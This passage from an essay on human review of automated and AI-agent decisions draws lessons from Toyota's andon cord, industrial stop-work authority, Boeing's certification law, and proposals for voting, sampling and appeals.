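A worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a problem pulls a cord or, in newer plants, presses a button. A light and a chime call the team leader, and often the problem is fixed before the car reaches the end of that workstation, so the line never stops. Otherwise, the line stops until they have fixed it.

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM factory in California as a joint plant called NUMMI. The factory had been notorious for bad quality, but with many of the same workers it was soon building cars about as well as Toyota's plants in Japan. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, recalled in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2010 that people from GM were surprised to hear that workers would have the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that workers would be obliged to stop it whenever they found a problem.

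The cord was one of many changes at NUMMI, so the plant's success can't be credited to the cord alone. When GM tried to copy Toyota's methods at another Californian plant, in Van Nuys, the attempt largely failed. Former staff have said that managers there still wanted the line to keep moving. Workers can also use the cord only for faults they can see from their own workstations. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. No one on the line would have pulled the cord over a pedal that matched its design.

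For a reviewer of AI, the most useful part of the arrangement is that the first pull is only a request for help. The payments company could add a button that holds a payment for an hour and alerts a colleague in the warehouse. A short hold causes little annoyance and needs no form, so it might cut F, the penalty for a needless stop, from 3 to 1, and C, the extra work, from 1 to 0.2. With B still at 5, the refusal threshold would fall from 50% to 1.2/6, or 20%. The reviewer would then ask about many payments they would not have dared to refuse outright.

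### Stop-work authority

Oil companies, chemical plants and builders often tell all workers, including contractors, that they may stop any job that looks unsafe. They call this stop-work authority, and their policies usually promise that nobody will be punished for using it in good faith. Its failures are better documented than its successes, which are hard to count because a job stopped in time leaves no accident to investigate.

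On 6 August 2012 a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The refinery kept the unit running while staff tried to find the source, and the pipe burst. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out just before it ignited, and the other, a firefighter in protective gear, escaped through the flames. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that employees had been reluctant to use their authority to stop work.

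The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had the authority to stop the job. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test showed a problem with the well. The crew settled on an explanation that made the reading seem harmless and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. Protection from retaliation would probably have made little difference, because the people in charge of the test had persuaded themselves that the well was sound.

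Shutting down a refinery unit is expensive and conspicuous, and most workers will never do it. A Toyota worker pulls the cord as a normal part of the job and often sees colleagues do it. Someone reviewing an AI agent that proposes hundreds of small actions a day has the same chance to practise refusing. A reviewer who sees two very large decisions a year is closer to the refinery worker, and would need some other way to get used to refusing, such as rehearsals.

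### Making a refusal stand

Two procedural changes would help a reviewer who has decided to refuse. The first is to require the same paperwork for either decision, so that refusing takes no extra work. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the UK's border watchlist, where officers reported thousands of bad records once they had a workable form. No one seems to have changed only the paperwork for reviewers of an AI system and counted the refusals.

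The second option is to let a refusal stand until a manager overturns it and writes down why. A payment would then no longer go through just because a busy manager didn't respond, and the written record would show which managers overturn refusals that later prove correct.

Bad refusals would also stand until someone answered them in writing. In the earlier example, where a reviewer wrongly stops about 20 payments a day, the manager would have to write 20 explanations a day to release them. A sensible manager would soon resent this, and some suppliers would wait needlessly. The company could accept explanations of a few words, such as the delivery note number, and set a deadline for answering. The rule suits only actions that can safely wait. Applied to bail, it would let one mistaken judge keep a harmless person locked up until a colleague had time to write an explanation.

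### Boeing's certifiers

American aviation is where a legislature has tried hardest to protect a reviewer's independence inside a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees inspect and certify aircraft on its behalf. They work in a separate unit, but Boeing pays them and loses money when they hold up a delivery.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress added *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) to the US Code in December 2020. The section bars supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with members of such units, and a supervisor who does so can face a civil penalty personally. Interference can be "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the member's work, or it can be giving the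 member other duties that conflict with certifying. Members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA.

Congress also ordered an expert review, which appeared in February 2024. The panel's report to the FAA drew on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Koenig (2024) reports that employees responsible for checking planes still doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. According to a summary of the findings, pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish a member through salary or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

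The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the regulator accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of these concerned quality control, but in one, an employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

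So a law against interference did not end interference, even at a company under about as much scrutiny as any in the world. Without the law there might have been more pressure, and the regulator might have had no grounds to act when it learned of this case. But the wording leaves gaps that an employer of AI reviewers could copy by accident. The ban covers supervisors, so a colleague of equal rank can pressure a member without breaking it. A supervisor could also punish a member with a disappointing pay rise, which is neither blatant nor egregious.

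A deployer could close the second gap by taking decisions about the reviewer's pay, contract renewal and place in the order of layoffs away from anyone who gains when the reviewer approves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a similar separation of roles, which nobody has yet tested on AI agents. At the payments company, the reviewer could report to the head of audit while the purchasing department keeps running the agent.

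Reviewers who are separated from the work know less about it. The better bail judges beat the algorithm by using facts it didn't have, and the person who knows whether the goods arrived works in the warehouse, probably next to whoever ordered them. The company could ask the warehouse staff for the facts and leave the decision to the independent reviewer. This is slower, but it doesn't require one person to be both well informed and free of any interest in the result.

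### Institutionalised distrust

All these repairs assume that a reviewer with enough time and protection will mostly do the job well. Johann Laux, in a 2023 article that the EDPS summarises, instead assumes that reviewers may be incompetent or self-interested. Democracies earn trust partly by planning for officials like that, with elections, courts and limited terms. Laux wants to build the same suspicion into the oversight of AI, and calls this "institutionalised distrust".

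The proposal has six principles. An organisation must justify its use of an automated system. People in oversight roles should serve limited terms or rotate. Several people should share important decisions. No overseeing body should have too broad a remit. The people affected must be able to go to court. And the organisation should be open about how its oversight works, including whether it is real or only symbolic.

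Rotation makes it harder for a reviewer or auditor to grow too close to the people whose work they check, but it also moves reviewers on just as they become good at the job. There is also evidence against rotation from American electricity regulators, where longer terms were associated with more price reviews. This suggests that people with secure positions are more willing to challenge the people they oversee. A company can get some of the benefits of both rotation and job security by giving reviewers permanent contracts and rotating the teams they review.

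Collective decisions can reduce both kinds of error if the members judge separately. Take the earlier reviewers who each refuse 60% of wrong payments and 5% of right ones. Three of them voting by majority would compare with a single reviewer like this:

| Rule | Wrong payments sent | Right payments stopped | Daily cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 3.2 | 19.6 | 359 |
| Majority of three | 2.8 | 2.8 | 287 |

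The vote removes most of the needless stops and a few of the wrong payments. It doesn't need three full-time reviewers, because the third reviews only the 41 or so payments a day on which the first two disagree. Requiring two people to approve every payment was cheaper still in the earlier table, at 204, but it stopped 38 good payments a day. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from voting would be smaller in practice. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision and one who judges in parallel without knowing it. Only parallel review gives results close to these.

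Laux's principle of openness includes publishing the results of human oversight tests. Green would require agencies to test their oversight before relying on it, and publication would let outsiders see whether it still works a year later. A welfare office might report each quarter how many planted errors its reviewers caught, at what workload, and how many correct refusals managers overturned. Those figures would be useful to journalists and claimants' lawyers. The office would have a motive to plant easy errors, so someone else should choose them.

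Publicity can also make reviewers less willing to refuse a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges were presumably protecting themselves in case a released defendant made the news. An organisation that publishes its test results should therefore report them by office, not by individual reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that data on how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use it in appraisals.

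### Doing without the individual reviewer

If most people who overrule an algorithm do worse than it does, an organisation could stop asking people to review each decision. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions in the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct. Anthropic has partly automated approval for coding agents by letting a classifier approve most actions. The usual substitute for individual review combines automatic checks before the decision, human review of a sample of decisions afterwards, and a right of appeal.

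Automatic checks work well on errors that somebody has thought of. The payments company's software could compare every bill with the order and the earlier bills. It could then return the 60 bills that show a warning sign to the suppliers and ask for a signed delivery note. That might stop 6 of the 8 wrong payments a day without any reviewer. The other 2 would be among the 340 payments that look ordinary.

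Suppose a person then examines 20 of those 340 a day, after the money has gone. The sample will include one of the wrong payments only about once every eight or nine working days. Sampling is much better at revealing a sudden fault. If a bad update makes 40 ordinary-looking payments wrong in one day, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. An error that affects only a small group, such as suppliers with foreign addresses, could go undetected for weeks. The EDPS recommends choosing samples that represent different groups, and examining more of the high-risk cases and those the system has little confidence in.

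Appeals are useful because the person affected often knows what the system got wrong. A claimant can produce the missing payslip, and a patient can ask someone to read the medical file. But few people appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts 1,000 people's benefits and 5% of them appeal. Even if they all win, appeals correct only 50 mistakes, while the overloaded reviewer who catches 17% of errors would have prevented 170. Appeals also don't correct errors in someone's favour.

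An agency could make its appeals more useful by asking people for their side before a decision takes effect. For example, it could send claimants a letter stating the income figure it plans to use and give them three weeks to correct it. This would bring in information that neither the software nor a hurried reviewer has. People who are ill, homeless or afraid of officials would still be the least likely to answer.

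Without individual review, nobody looks at most decisions before they take effect. For many small payments this matters little, and it is more honest than giving a reviewer 10 seconds per case. It matters more for a family whose benefit stops in March and who lose their home before winning their appeal in September. The organisation also loses people who see enough cases to notice that a rule is wrong, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt's averaged incomes. Auditors who examine a sample could also notice, if they are allowed to question the rule and not just check that the software applied it.

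Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's data, cannot be corrected through later sampling or appeals. An organisation that automates everything else will probably keep a person to review these actions, and that person will seldom have to decide anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that reviewers should regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they still know enough to judge it. The department would have to pay for those hours soon after saving money by dropping its other reviewers.
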